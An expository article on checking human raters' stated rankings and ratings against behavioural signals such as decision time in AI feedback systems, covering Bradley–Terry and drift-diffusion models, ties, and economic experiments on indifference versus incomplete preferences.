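# Checking ratings and rankings against behaviour when people steer an AI system

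## What raters tell a system and what the interface records

Some AI systems adjust their settings or parameters to fit people's judgements of their outputs. A person, called the rater, scores a summary or picks the better of two answers. These deliberate scores and choices are stated feedback. The interface can also record behavioural signals that nobody asks the rater for, such as how many seconds the rater took to answer, how often they moved an item, and how many rounds they completed before stopping. Researchers have a reason to compare the two kinds of record because raters misread, tire, shift their standards and sometimes have no opinion.

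In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, written in 2022 and published in 2026, Ou, Mayer and colleagues describe a system of this kind in which a language model summarizes a news article under four adjustable settings. Two settings control length, and the other two, top-p and temperature, control how far the wording may depart from the model's most likely choice. The rater tries to make the article as short as possible without losing its meaning.

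Suppose each round shows four summaries, A to D. In the first round, a rater drags C to the top, ties A and D for second place and puts B in a box marked "I don't know". This takes 40 seconds and six moves, because the rater temporarily places D third. For the first four rounds, the system tries settings spread evenly over the possible range. From the fifth round, an optimiser uses the earlier answers to propose new settings, and the rater may stop as soon as a summary is good enough. The task ends automatically after twenty rounds.

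Four summaries make six pairs. The rater has put C above both A and D, tied A with D, and left open the three pairs that include B. Ou and colleagues discarded ties and "I don't know" answers before passing rankings to the optimiser, because it could not represent them and a made-up order would have added noise. The optimiser would therefore learn from only two of the six pairs, and it would not use the 40 seconds or the six moves.

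### One rater with an optimiser, many raters with a reward model

This session is a case of human-in-the-loop optimisation, in which a procedure proposes outputs, a person judges them, and the procedure uses those judgements to choose the next proposals. The usual procedure is Bayesian optimisation. It estimates how much the rater would like the output at every combination of settings, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then picks the next settings by balancing regions that look promising against regions it hasn't explored. The estimated liking is a latent utility, a score inferred from the rater's judgements and never entered directly. The whole process depends on one person. A mistake in round six affects what they see in round seven, their patience limits the data, and they decide when to stop.

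A reward model learns from human preferences to score an AI system's outputs, and developers train the system to earn high scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors compared two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds per answer on average. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, giving six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

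The standard way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It ties the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B to the difference between their scores, *r*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices. Adding ten points to every score would leave the chances unchanged, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

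Paid raters each give many judgements. The contractors of Christiano and colleagues each compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for a task, and Ouyang and colleagues covered some 33,000 training prompts with a team of about 40. People often describe reward-model data as many raters with few judgements each, which fits chatbot users who occasionally see two responses side by side or a thumbs-up button, but not paid raters. The number of raters matters less than the pooling of their judgements. A reward model usually fits one set of scores to all the raters' judgements, although Ouyang and colleagues found that their training raters agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. A long decision time in pooled data may come from a hard pair or a slow rater, and only a log that records which rater made each judgement can help to separate the two.

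### The answer formats

Ou and colleagues sort answer formats by how many outputs the rater judges at once and by whether the answer is a score, an order or a mixture of the two. They built all the formats below except pairwise comparison without a tie, and gave each of the six an "I don't know" option.

| Format | What the rater does | What the answer conveys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
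| Single rating | Scores one output on a scale | How good the output seems by itself | Any direct comparison |
| Pairwise comparison without a tie | Picks the better of two | Direction of the preference | Equality and preference strength |
| Pairwise comparison with a tie | Picks one or calls them equal | Direction or equality | Preference strength |
| Several ratings at once | Scores each output on its own scale | Order, ties and distances, all by calculation | Whether the rater meant a small gap |
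| Ranking without ties | Gives every output its own place | A full order | Equality and distances |
| Ranking with ties | May put outputs on the same place | An order with equal places | Distances |
| Ranking with labelled distances | Puts outputs on places with names such as "Excellent" or "Terrible" | Order, ties and rough distances | Differences finer than the labels |

A single rating is the easiest answer to store but the hardest to keep consistent, because the rater has to remember what 70 meant. A 70 in the second round may mean something different by the ninth, after the rater has seen much better summaries. Comparisons avoid the scale but carry little information. A ranking of four outputs has 24 possible answers without ties and 75 with them. Neither kind of ranking shows how outputs from different rounds compare. The best output in round three may be worse than the worst in round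 eight, and the ranks would look the same. Repeating an output can provide an anchor between rounds. Labelled distances can also link rounds, since "Excellent" is supposed to mean roughly the same thing each time, though the meaning of labels can drift just as slider ratings can.

Raters can also express more than the system receives. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (February 2026 edition), Lambert notes that developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as additional data. Some developers collect comparisons on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". An early project at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Raters there could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the developers reduced each judgement to a win or loss before training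 the reward model.

### What goes into the log

The definitions that follow are those of Ou and colleagues, applied to the imaginary first round.

Decision time per round is the time from when the outputs appear to the rater's last action on the interface, here 40 seconds. Decision time per item divides this by the number of outputs, which gives ten seconds. Both include reading time, so longer summaries raise them whatever the rater thinks of the content. In psychologists' drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, so close choices tend to take longer. But a long text or an interruption also adds time, and these causes can't be separated using decision time alone. Ou and colleagues kept only participants who spent more than three seconds on every round of summaries, or more than one second on every round of pictures in a parallel task. This minimum excludes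 people who click through without reading, but not people who leave partway through a round.

Moves are the operations the rater uses to order the outputs, and the example has six. They exist only in ranking formats, so a single rating has nothing to compare them with. A high count may come from second thoughts or from clumsy dragging.

In this design, a rater cannot end the task during the first four rounds or continue past the twentieth. A rater who presses "I'm satisfied" in round twenty has the same round count as one who runs out of rounds, so an analyst needs to know why each rater stopped as well as the count.

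Tied pairs are pairs of outputs that the rater placed or scored the same. In the example, A and D are the only tied pair. Three summaries in the same place would have made three tied pairs, and all four would have made six, whereas a pairwise comparison can yield at most one tie per round. Part of any difference in tie counts between formats therefore comes from how many ties each format allows. By contrast, Ou and colleagues count how often a rater ticked "I don't know" during a task, so using it for B adds only one to the count but leaves three pairs open.

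Ties and "I don't know" can count as either stated feedback or behaviour. Each is a statement in form, since the rater chose it from the available answers and meant something by it. Yet Ou and colleagues list both counts among their behaviour measures, with some justification. A rater who ties half of all pairs has stated no preference about that half, and the rate shows how that person uses the interface. *XFlow* (2026), a paper on marking lesions in chest X-rays, gives a statistical version of this idea. Its human readers ranked three outlines of a lesion, with ties allowed, and the analysis used Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which adds one parameter for how often ties occur. The reciprocal of that parameter serves as an index of how finely a reader discriminates, so ties taken together give information about the rater as well as the outputs.

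### Equally good, or no settled judgement

Indifference means that the rater has compared two outputs and finds them equally good. An incomplete preference means that the rater has no settled judgement about whether one is better or both are equal. Suppose one summary is short but omits a name, and another includes the name but is twenty words longer. One rater may decide that the two faults balance and be content with either summary. Another may not know how to weigh the missing name against the extra words, and be reluctant to call the summaries equal. Economists have devised formal tests to distinguish these two states, but in an ordinary log both can look like hesitation followed by a more or less arbitrary click.

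*The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), a doctoral thesis on human-in-the-loop systems, reserves "preference" for the rater's internal state, "judgement" for the process that leads from it and "choice" for the visible act. The interface receives the choice, and the thesis points out that this choice need not reflect the preference behind it. The thesis is less precise about completeness, the assumption that people can always compare two options. It counts both "I don't know" and "I don't care" as possible failures of this assumption, but in standard economic usage indifference satisfies it, because "equally good" is a settled answer.

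As early as 2017, Christiano and colleagues let raters prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them, and treated the last two answers differently. They stored "equal" as a label split evenly between the clips, which pulls the two predicted scores towards each other. They left "unable to compare" out of the database, so it had no effect on the scores. This preserves the meaning of both answers but discards the information that a pair was hard to judge. A slider for rating a single output is worse, because a rater who leaves it in the middle may mean that the output is average or that they have no opinion.

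A forced choice doesn't show whether a rater found two options equally good or couldn't decide between them. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example with two one-line summaries of a post about a road trip. Of 22 people, 11 chose each summary. The same split could occur if all 22 found the summaries equally good and picked at random, if all were unable to decide, or if they formed two camps with firm and opposite tastes.

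Forcing raters to choose also distorts results when preferences aren't evenly split. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model will misjudge preference strength if raters who see a tie have to choose and do so at random. Suppose that, of 100 raters, 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 find them equal. Without a tie button, the 40 split evenly and the count becomes 65 to 35, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a score gap of 0.62. Davidson's model would give a gap of 1.10 from the original answers. This example assumes that raters break ties at random. Real raters may well break them by length or by position on the screen, in which case the error would be different and less predictable.

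A common remedy is to leave out the doubtful cases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, did not let raters call two answers equally good. Their only alternative to choosing one was to declare that neither was valid. In 22 per cent of the samples, raters disagreed and the overall preference came out at zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* excluded these samples from training as low-confidence preferences. An overall zero here reflects disagreement between raters and does not show that any one of them was indifferent.

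### When two signals agree

Psychologists speak of convergent validity when different measures of the same thing agree. Ou applies the idea to human-in-the-loop systems and calls behaviour and responses two channels of information that can verify each other. If a rater scores C far above B and quickly picks C when the two are paired, the score, the choice and its speed each make the others more believable as signs of a strong preference.

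How much agreement between two signals should raise our confidence in them depends on where their errors come from. Suppose each signal points to the wrong one of two summaries one time in five. If their errors are independent, the signals agree 68 per cent of the time and are wrong in about 6 per cent of those cases. If a single cause produces both errors, the signals always agree but are still wrong in 20 per cent of cases, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond what one signal provides.

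The same bias can easily affect both what raters say and what the interface records. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Such a rater would probably choose fast and state a strong preference, so the two records would agree even though the chosen answer was false. Lambert describes a bias towards completions that begin well, which could have the same effect on a rater who reads only the first lines. Collecting more judgements from the same raters does not necessarily help. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters who had trained it. A good result shows that the model fits their judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what matters.

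Sometimes the interface causes the agreement. Every move takes time, so moves and decision time rise together even when a rater shuffles the summaries at random. In the first round above, leaving A and D in the same place created a tied pair and probably saved a move. If raters who tie more also move less, the reason may be clearer judgement, or only that a tie takes less dragging.

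## Theory: what decision time says about preference strength

People take longer to choose between things they like about equally. The economics paper *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; final version 2021) traces this finding to a 1937 study of favourite colours. Thirty years later, psychologists found that people are also slower to pick the larger of two numbers when the numbers are close. The usual explanation is that people don't know beforehand that they like two options equally, and finding this out takes longer than noticing a clear difference. This would explain why they spend extra time on a choice where they lose nothing by taking either option.

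### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model turns this explanation into formulas. In the model, a rater comparing summaries A and B adds up small impressions, some favouring A and some favouring B, in a running total that starts at zero. The total drifts by *v* per unit of time, where *v* is how much more the rater likes A than B, and noise pushes it up and down. The rater picks A when the total reaches a threshold *b*, and B when it reaches −*b*. The total moves almost straight to the threshold when *v* is large, but it wanders when *v* is close to zero, which makes the answer come later and depend more on chance.

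In symbols, the total at time *t* is

$$X_t = vt + W_t$$

where *W* is standard Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows by one per unit of time. The decision time *T* is the moment when *X* first reaches *b* or −*b*.

The chance of picking A follows from a property of this process: the average of $e^{-2vX_t}$ stays at 1, its starting value. At the moment of decision, *X* equals *b* with some probability *p* and −*b* with probability 1 − *p*. Therefore

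$$p\,e^{-2bv} + (1-p)\,e^{2bv} = 1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}$$

The mean time comes from the fact that the noise averages to zero. The average total at the moment of decision must then equal *v* times the mean decision time. It also equals *b*(2*p* − 1), which simplifies to *b* tanh(*bv*), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Dividing by *v* gives

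$$E[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

As *v* approaches zero, the mean time rises to its maximum of *b*². Now record each answer as *Z*, with +1 for A and −1 for B. The average of *Z* over many answers is tanh(*bv*), and dividing it by the mean time leaves something very simple:

$$\frac{E[Z]}{E[T]} = \frac{v}{b}$$

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to estimate utilities from choices and response times together.

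The formula for *p* is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the score gap $r_A - r_B$ equal to 2*bv*. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026), which applies drift-diffusion to the raters behind language models, notes that an analyst who ignores decision times is left with exactly this model. The score gap therefore mixes preference strength, *v*, with the threshold, *b*. A gap of 2 may come from a rater with *v* = 1 and *b* = 1, or from one with *v* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.

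### What time adds when choices stop changing

With the threshold fixed at *b* = 1, the formulas give the values below. The last column is the standard deviation of a single decision time.

| Preference strength *v* | Picks the better output | Mean time | Spread of a single time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
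| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Choice rates change most when preferences are weak, then level off as preferences get stronger. A rater with *v* = 3 picks the worse output about once in 400 answers, and a rater with *v* = 6 does so about once in 160,000. No practical amount of data would reveal that difference, but the mean decision time at *v* = 6 is half that at *v* = 3.

Individual decision times vary a great deal, so the analyst needs several answers before their average is informative. To separate a preference strength of *v* = 0.2 from *v* = 1 by two standard errors, the analyst needs roughly 17 answers to each pair using choices, or nearly 80 using times. Separating *v* = 1 from *v* = 3 takes about 30 answers using choices, or 8 using times. Separating *v* = 3 from *v* = 6 takes some 1,600 using choices, or about 6 using times. Li and colleagues compare the variances of their estimators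 and also conclude that times help most where preferences are strong and add little where they are weak.

In the model, fast decisions are more useful to an analyst than slow ones, although the intuitive use of decision time is to look for hesitation. When a person chooses the same output every time, the choices no longer distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one, but the speed of the decisions does. Hesitation between two similar outputs adds little, because the analyst could learn much the same thing sooner from inconsistent choices.

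### Cautious and hasty raters

A rater who demands twice as much evidence (*b* = 2) and judges a pair with *v* = 1 picks the better output 98 per cent of the time and takes 1.93 time units on average. The rater in the table took only 0.99 units for a pair with *v* = 0.2. The cautious rater takes about twice as long even though their preference is five times as strong, so an analyst who read slow decisions as weak preferences would put the two in the wrong order.

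The ratio *v*/*b* doesn't solve this. It can order one rater's pairs by preference strength, but it can't compare raters, because at the same preference strength it is 0.5 for the cautious rater and 1 for the other. Choices and times together could in principle separate *v* from *b*. For the cautious rater, the log-odds of the choices give 2*bv* = 4 and the ratio is *v*/*b* = 0.5, so the only positive solution is *b* = 2 and *v* = 1. But this requires many answers to the same pair, and it fails when a rater picks the same output every time, since the log-odds then have no finite estimate.

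Echenique and colleagues instead assume that all raters share one threshold. They describe this as equivalent to a common "temperature" in the Bradley–Terry model, meaning that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given difference in liking. This assumption allows the method to work with anonymous raters who each answer once, but it looks doubtful for a pool that mixes careful raters with people hurrying through a paid task. A person's threshold may also drop during a long session, so comparing each response time with the rater's usual speed solves only part of the problem.

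### Thresholds that fall while the rater thinks

In many experiments, slow answers are less accurate than fast ones. A constant threshold implies that, for a given pair, they should be equally accurate. However long an answer takes, the total stands at either *b* or −*b* when it comes, and the odds that it favours the better output are always $e^{2bv}$.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, prove that accuracy on a given pair falls with decision time if and only if the threshold falls. If *v* = 1 and the threshold has dropped from 1 to 0.5 by the time the rater answers, the chance of picking the better option is 73 per cent instead of 88. Because tastes differ, the experiments the paper draws on usually count a choice as correct if the person picked the item they had earlier rated higher, so this line of research already checks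 ratings against later choices.

The explanation for a falling threshold lies in what people know when they start. A constant threshold is the best policy for someone who knows how far apart the options are and is unsure only which one is better. If the total is still near zero after a long time, that person puts it down to noise and carries on as if from the beginning. Fudenberg and colleagues consider someone who doesn't know the size of the difference. This person starts with a normally distributed belief about the value of each option and pays a constant cost *c* for each unit of thinking time. For them, a total near zero after a long time is a sign that the options are nearly equal, and then more thought isn't worth its cost. New evidence also shifts their belief less once a lot of it has accumulated. After a long time, the best threshold is close to

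$$\bar b(t) = \frac{1}{2c\,(\sigma_0^{-2} + \alpha^{-2}t)}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the initial belief and *α* is the noisiness of the impressions. The threshold shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/*t*, and doubling the cost of time halves it.

More thinking can go with worse answers, even though someone forced to wait gains information and answers better. People who can stop when they like stop early when the evidence is clear, which happens mostly with easy pairs, so their slow answers are the ones where the evidence stayed weak. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, over many decisions by one person, this selection always offsets the benefit of the extra information.

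The result assumes that people start with a correct belief about how different the options tend to be, and that the cost of time is constant. If the cost can change freely over time, almost any pattern of choices and times is consistent with optimal behaviour. A rater who speeds up as lunch approaches is a mild example of a changing cost. The initial belief matters because people think longer about two houses than about two lunch dishes, even when the difference in value is the same, as they expect houses to differ more. An optimiser could easily make such expectations wrong, because its later proposals tend to be more alike than its early ones.

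Comparisons between people can show the opposite pattern. Fudenberg and colleagues cite studies in which faster people were less often correct, and their model produces this result if impulsive people find thinking more burdensome. A slow answer is therefore grounds for doubt when it is slow for that rater, but much weaker grounds when it is slow only compared with another rater's.

### How well times recover preferences in the laboratory

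In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) used four sets of decisions about money to test how much an analyst can learn from decision times. Two sets involved gambles, one involved choosing between money now and more money later, and one involved dividing money with a stranger. They estimated a parameter such as patience or loss aversion from each person's choices, then used it to calculate how close each offer came to leaving that person indifferent. In all four sets, people were slowest when they were close to indifferent.

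In one of the gambling experiments, all 61 participants first saw the same offer, a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. The 44 who turned it down all made the same choice, so that choice can't be used to tell which of them disliked losses most. But those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses over the full 30 decisions, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was similar in size among the 17 who accepted, but with so few people it could have been chance (p = 0.1). A correlation of 0.43 is enough to sort a group roughly, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in ranks, so it would often misplace an individual.

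Konovalov and Krajbich also estimated preferences from decision times alone. Their simplest method took the slowest tenth of a person's decisions and averaged the parameter values at which those offers would have left the person indifferent. These estimates had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates from choices, and did better than a drift-diffusion model whose other settings were the same for everyone. The method works because slow decisions occurred almost only near indifference, whereas fast ones occur at any preference strength. This pattern may depend on laboratory conditions. In two of the four datasets, people were in a brain scanner and had a limit of three or ten seconds per decision. At home, the slowest tenth would also include decisions delayed by interruptions.

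Their most useful result for checking a rater is that people took longer over choices they later reversed. In two of the experiments, people faced the same problems twice. When choosing between payments now and later, they took a median of 1.36 seconds over decisions they would reverse and 1.17 seconds over those they would repeat. For gambles, the figures were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. The link held after the researchers allowed for the estimated difference in value between the options, so a slow answer was more likely to change even when the choice did not look especially close.

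Inferring preference strength from decision time assumes that people decide in broadly the same way. Konovalov and Krajbich imagine Anne and Bob, who both prefer $40 in two weeks to $25 today. If Anne takes five seconds to choose and Bob takes ten, Anne is probably more patient. But if she relies on a rule of thumb while Bob works through the numbers, their times reflect their methods more than their patience.

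A second difficulty is that practice can mask the slowing expected from harder choices. One of the gambling experiments chose each new offer based on earlier answers, which brings the offers closer to indifference and should slow people down. But people also get faster with practice. Konovalov and Krajbich expected these effects to work against each other and left that experiment out of the estimates based on decision times. The same conflict arises when an optimiser homes in on good outputs, so decision times could stay flat even as the choices get harder and the rater becomes more practised.

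### Reading time

The decisions in those experiments took a few seconds and involved a couple of numbers. When people compare summaries, the logged time also includes reading. Psychologists call the time not spent weighing evidence non-decision time. Li and colleagues assume that it is known and that it is the same for every pair a given person sees. In their simulations, results were only slightly worse when it was unknown. The second assumption is harder to drop, and it fails when texts differ in length because longer texts take longer to read.

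If one unit of time in the model lasts 1.5 seconds, then at *b* = 1 a rater with *v* = 3 answers about one second sooner, on average, than a rater with *v* = 0.2. If raters also spend an average of 20 seconds reading, with a standard deviation of five seconds, the reading times of two answers will typically differ by several seconds, and the answer with the weaker preference will be slower in only about 55 per cent of cases. An analyst would need more than 200 answers at each value of *v* to detect the one-second difference at two standard errors.

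More data removes random variation but not a systematic difference in length. If the rater reads four words per second, four extra words add a second, which is as long as the whole effect, so pairs of long summaries would look like close choices. Reading time also distorts the ratio of choices to time. If the mean time includes 20 seconds of reading, a preference of *v* = 3 appears about 1.3 times as strong as one of *v* = 1, instead of three times as strong. The differences in decision time are small compared with those 20 seconds, so the ratio mostly reflects the choice rate, which levels off as preferences get stronger.

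Raters skim, reread and often form a view halfway through, so subtracting a reading time estimated from word count does not reliably isolate the time they spent deciding. Response time also depends on where the texts differ. A false date in the last sentence may produce a strong preference, but only once the rater reaches it, while a spelling mistake in the first line can settle a close comparison at once.

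The formulas above describe one choice between two options, but the time taken to rank four summaries covers several comparisons plus dragging the summaries into order. The basic model also doesn't account for a tie button, which gives a rater whose total stays near zero another way to finish. Some of the slowest answers would then be recorded as ties instead of choices.

### Preferences without a model of the noise

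Both drift-diffusion and Bradley–Terry assume that noise is equally likely to push a judgement by a given amount in either direction. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the noise can take any form, choice frequencies alone can't establish which option has the higher average utility. Suppose a rater's liking varies with mood. In six moods out of ten, summary B seems better by one point, and in the other four A seems better by three. The rater chooses B 60 per cent of the time, yet A is better by 0.6 points on average. Their own example is a person whose taste for risk fluctuates. This person takes a sure payment of 1 over a one-in-twenty chance of 20 in 60 per cent of cases, although the gamble has the higher average utility.

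Decision times restore some of that information under one assumption, that a larger difference in liking at the moment of choice leads to a faster answer. In the example, the four choices of A would come quickly and the six choices of B slowly, which warns the analyst that the majority is misleading. The exact criterion concerns the order in which answers arrive. Let *p* be the share of answers that favour A, and let $F_A(t)$ be the fraction of those answers given by time *t*, with $F_B(t)$ defined likewise for B. The rater prefers A on average if

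$$p\,F_A(t) \;\ge\; (1-p)\,F_B(t) \qquad \text{for every } t$$

In other words, A must never be behind in the running count. In the example, A leads four to nil before B overtakes it, so neither output meets the criterion and the analyst should reach no conclusion. When there is a majority, the criterion either confirms it or leaves the matter open. When choices split evenly, it can break the tie. The 22 people mentioned earlier, who divided 11 to 11 over two summaries of a road trip, would count as preferring one summary on average if those who chose it had been consistently faster. This reading treats the group as a single rater whose preference fluctuates, and it assumes that people who like one summary are not simply quicker in general.

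With symmetric noise, an analyst can also use response times to rank two options that nobody compared directly. If a rater picks Z over X slowly and Z over Y quickly, X is closer to Z and therefore better than Y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this inference requires a particular percentile of the response times, not their average. The percentile is the share of answers against Z divided by the share for it. If 80 per cent of answers favour Z, the analyst should take the time by which a quarter of the answers for Z had arrived. At 60 per cent, it is the time by which two thirds had arrived.

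The main criterion has a practical advantage for long texts because it compares two sets of answers to the same pair. Both sets therefore involve the same amount of text, and timing noise unrelated to the choice does little harm. Timing noise related to the choice is a bigger problem. For example, someone who habitually clicks the left-hand output will do so fast, and the theory can explain that only as a momentary strong preference for whatever was on the left. The criterion also needs the whole distribution of times for a pair, which requires many answers to it, whereas an optimiser's rater normally sees each pair once.

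### Ratings on a scale

A rating of a single output involves no comparison, so there is no difference in liking to measure. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, adapt the idea to surveys that record happiness or preferences in fixed categories. Such answers are hard to average because the categories don't show how much people within them differ. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters call one system's summaries "good" and the rest call them "poor", while a second system gets 55 "good" ratings. The first looks better, but if its 40 critics detest it and the second system's critics are only mildly disappointed, the second may have the higher average. The usual statistical models can rank the two only because they assume a shape for the hidden distribution of opinion.

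Liu and Netzer assume instead that people answer faster the further their opinion lies from a threshold of indecision, which here is the boundary between "good" and "poor". Fast "poor" ratings then indicate strong dislike, and slow ones indicate that the rater nearly said "good". Response times can therefore help distinguish between people who gave the same answer, and an analyst can use them to test the assumed distribution. Their online survey experiment confirmed that people answer faster when their opinion is further from the threshold.

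The assumption fits a scale with two answers best. A middle category has a boundary on each side, so a slow "average" could come from someone leaning either way. On a 100-point slider, every opinion is close to a boundary, and much of the response time is spent positioning the handle. It is also a problem if a rater's standards shift during a session, because the boundary shifts with them. Nor can the method detect a rater who has no opinion and clicks "average" at once, because a fast answer looks like a settled judgement.

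## Theory and economic experiments: indifference and incomplete preferences

Decision time can indicate how strong a preference is, but only when the rater has one. Economists define both preference and its absence with a single relation, written A ≿ B, meaning "A is at least as good as B". Under this relation, any two options fall into one of four cases.

| A ≿ B | B ≿ A | State |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | Strict preference for A |
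| False | True | Strict preference for B |
| True | True | Indifference |
| False | False | Incomparability |

Preferences are complete if the last row never applies. Most economic models also assume transitivity, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Theories of incomplete preferences usually describe a person with several standards, who prefers one option only when all of them agree. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, set out two versions. In one, which goes back to Robert Aumann in 1962, the standards are a set *U* of utility functions:

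$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(A) \ge u(B)\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

The other version keeps a single utility function but allows several beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Either version could describe someone rating summaries. They may not know how much a missing name matters, or they may know that but be unsure whether readers can guess the name.

In the earlier example, suppose A omits the name and has 40 words, while B includes it and has 60. A rater who thinks the missing name is exactly as bad as the 20 extra words is indifferent between A and B. Another rater thinks the missing name could be as bad as 10 extra words or as bad as 30. A is better if the figure is 10 and B is better if it is 30, so the two are incomparable for this rater.

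### The small-improvement test

Cutting five unnecessary words from A gives a version, A+, that both raters prefer to A. The indifferent rater must also prefer A+ to B, because A+ is better than A, which this rater considers exactly as good as B. The undecided rater need not prefer A+ to B. Counting the missing name as extra words, A+ comes to 45 words by the lenient standard and 65 by the strict one, against 60 for B, so A+ is still better than B by the lenient standard and worse by the strict one.

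If A and B seem equal to a rater, and the rater still does not prefer A after it is slightly improved by cutting ten words, the rater was not indifferent. An indifferent rater would, in principle, prefer A after a cut of just one word. The size of the improvement needed before the rater prefers A also shows how wide the gap in their preferences is.

The test fails if the rater doesn't notice the improvement, so the rater should also compare A+ with A. Noise is harder to deal with. Suppose the cut raises an indifferent rater's chance of choosing the shorter summary over B from 50 to 55 per cent. The rater would still choose B 45 per cent of the time, and distinguishing 55 per cent from 50 by two standard errors would take about 400 forced choices. The test is more practical when raters can answer "equal", because rating both A and A+ equal to B already conflicts with preferring A+ to A.

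### What choices can reveal

If preferences are complete, someone who picks A over B shows that they like A at least as much as B. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that this inference doesn't hold when preferences are incomplete, because an undecided person who has to choose will still choose something.

Further choices can distinguish indecision from indifference. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, start from a standard consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. It implies that if someone would accept either A or B from one set of options, they should accept both or neither from any other set containing both. Suppose a rater would accept either A or B, and we add A+, which is plainly better than A. An indifferent rater now accepts only A+. An undecided rater rejects A but still accepts B, which breaks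 the rule. Eliaz and Ok build a theory on a weaker axiom under which this pattern indicates indecisiveness. Applying the test is difficult because the analyst has to know every option a person would accept, and most interfaces record only the one they picked.

A ranking with ties can't represent a rater who prefers A+ to A but can't compare B with either. If the rater puts B level with A+, the system records B as better than A. If they put B level with A, it records A+ as better than B. Any position for B records a preference the rater doesn't have, so the ranking can be accurate only if raters can give a separate "I don't know" answer.

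### Paying to postpone a choice

People who are undecided between two options might pay for more time if they expect to work out what they want, while people who are indifferent have no reason to, since either option will do. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested this with choices between gambles and sure amounts of money, where people could postpone a decision to a later session at a small cost. Some did, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". *Are preferences incomplete?* used a related design in which people chose among menus of gambles, and it treated their wish to keep options open as the sign of a missing preference.

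Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the conclusion depends on an assumed link between indecision and a taste for flexibility. Someone with a clear preference today may still want flexibility because they expect that preference to change. And an undecided person has no reason to pay for a delay if they don't expect to know any better later.

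*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) used consumer goods instead of gambles. Some participants had to choose a headset, while others could pay a little to postpone the choice until the end of the experiment. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35 per cent used the option, and choices were more coherent among people who had it. We would expect this if people postponed choices they would otherwise have made arbitrarily. But people also put off a purchase when nothing on offer is good enough, even if the goods are easy to compare.

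A paid rater who presses "skip" gives much weaker evidence of a missing preference than a participant who pays to postpone a choice, because skipping is free and usually saves the rater time.

### An "indifferent" button pressed too often

Cettolin and Riedl's experiments build small improvements into a list of choices. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Urn A had a known mixture, which changed by five balls from each of the list's 21 rows to the next. In each row, people could choose A, choose B or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a chance device picked for them.

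An indifferent person should tick that box at most once, because if 45 winning balls make urn A exactly as good as urn B, then 50 must make it better. Yet 48 per cent of participants ticked it at least twice, most of them in neighbouring rows. Indifference cannot explain this pattern, even though these participants had called themselves indifferent.

Cettolin and Riedl analysed a small sample, 35 of 55 participants, after excluding those who chose a plainly worse urn in the first or last row, though they found much the same result with everyone included. In a control experiment, with 40 participants in the analysis, they replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50. Ticking the box saved just as much effort there, but 90 per cent ticked it at most once. If people were ticking the box out of laziness or a loose understanding of "indifferent", they should have done so in both experiments. In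 a third experiment, which raised the unknown urn's prize to €20, about 60 per cent ticked the box at least twice, and the ticks moved towards rows where urn A was better, as the theory predicts.

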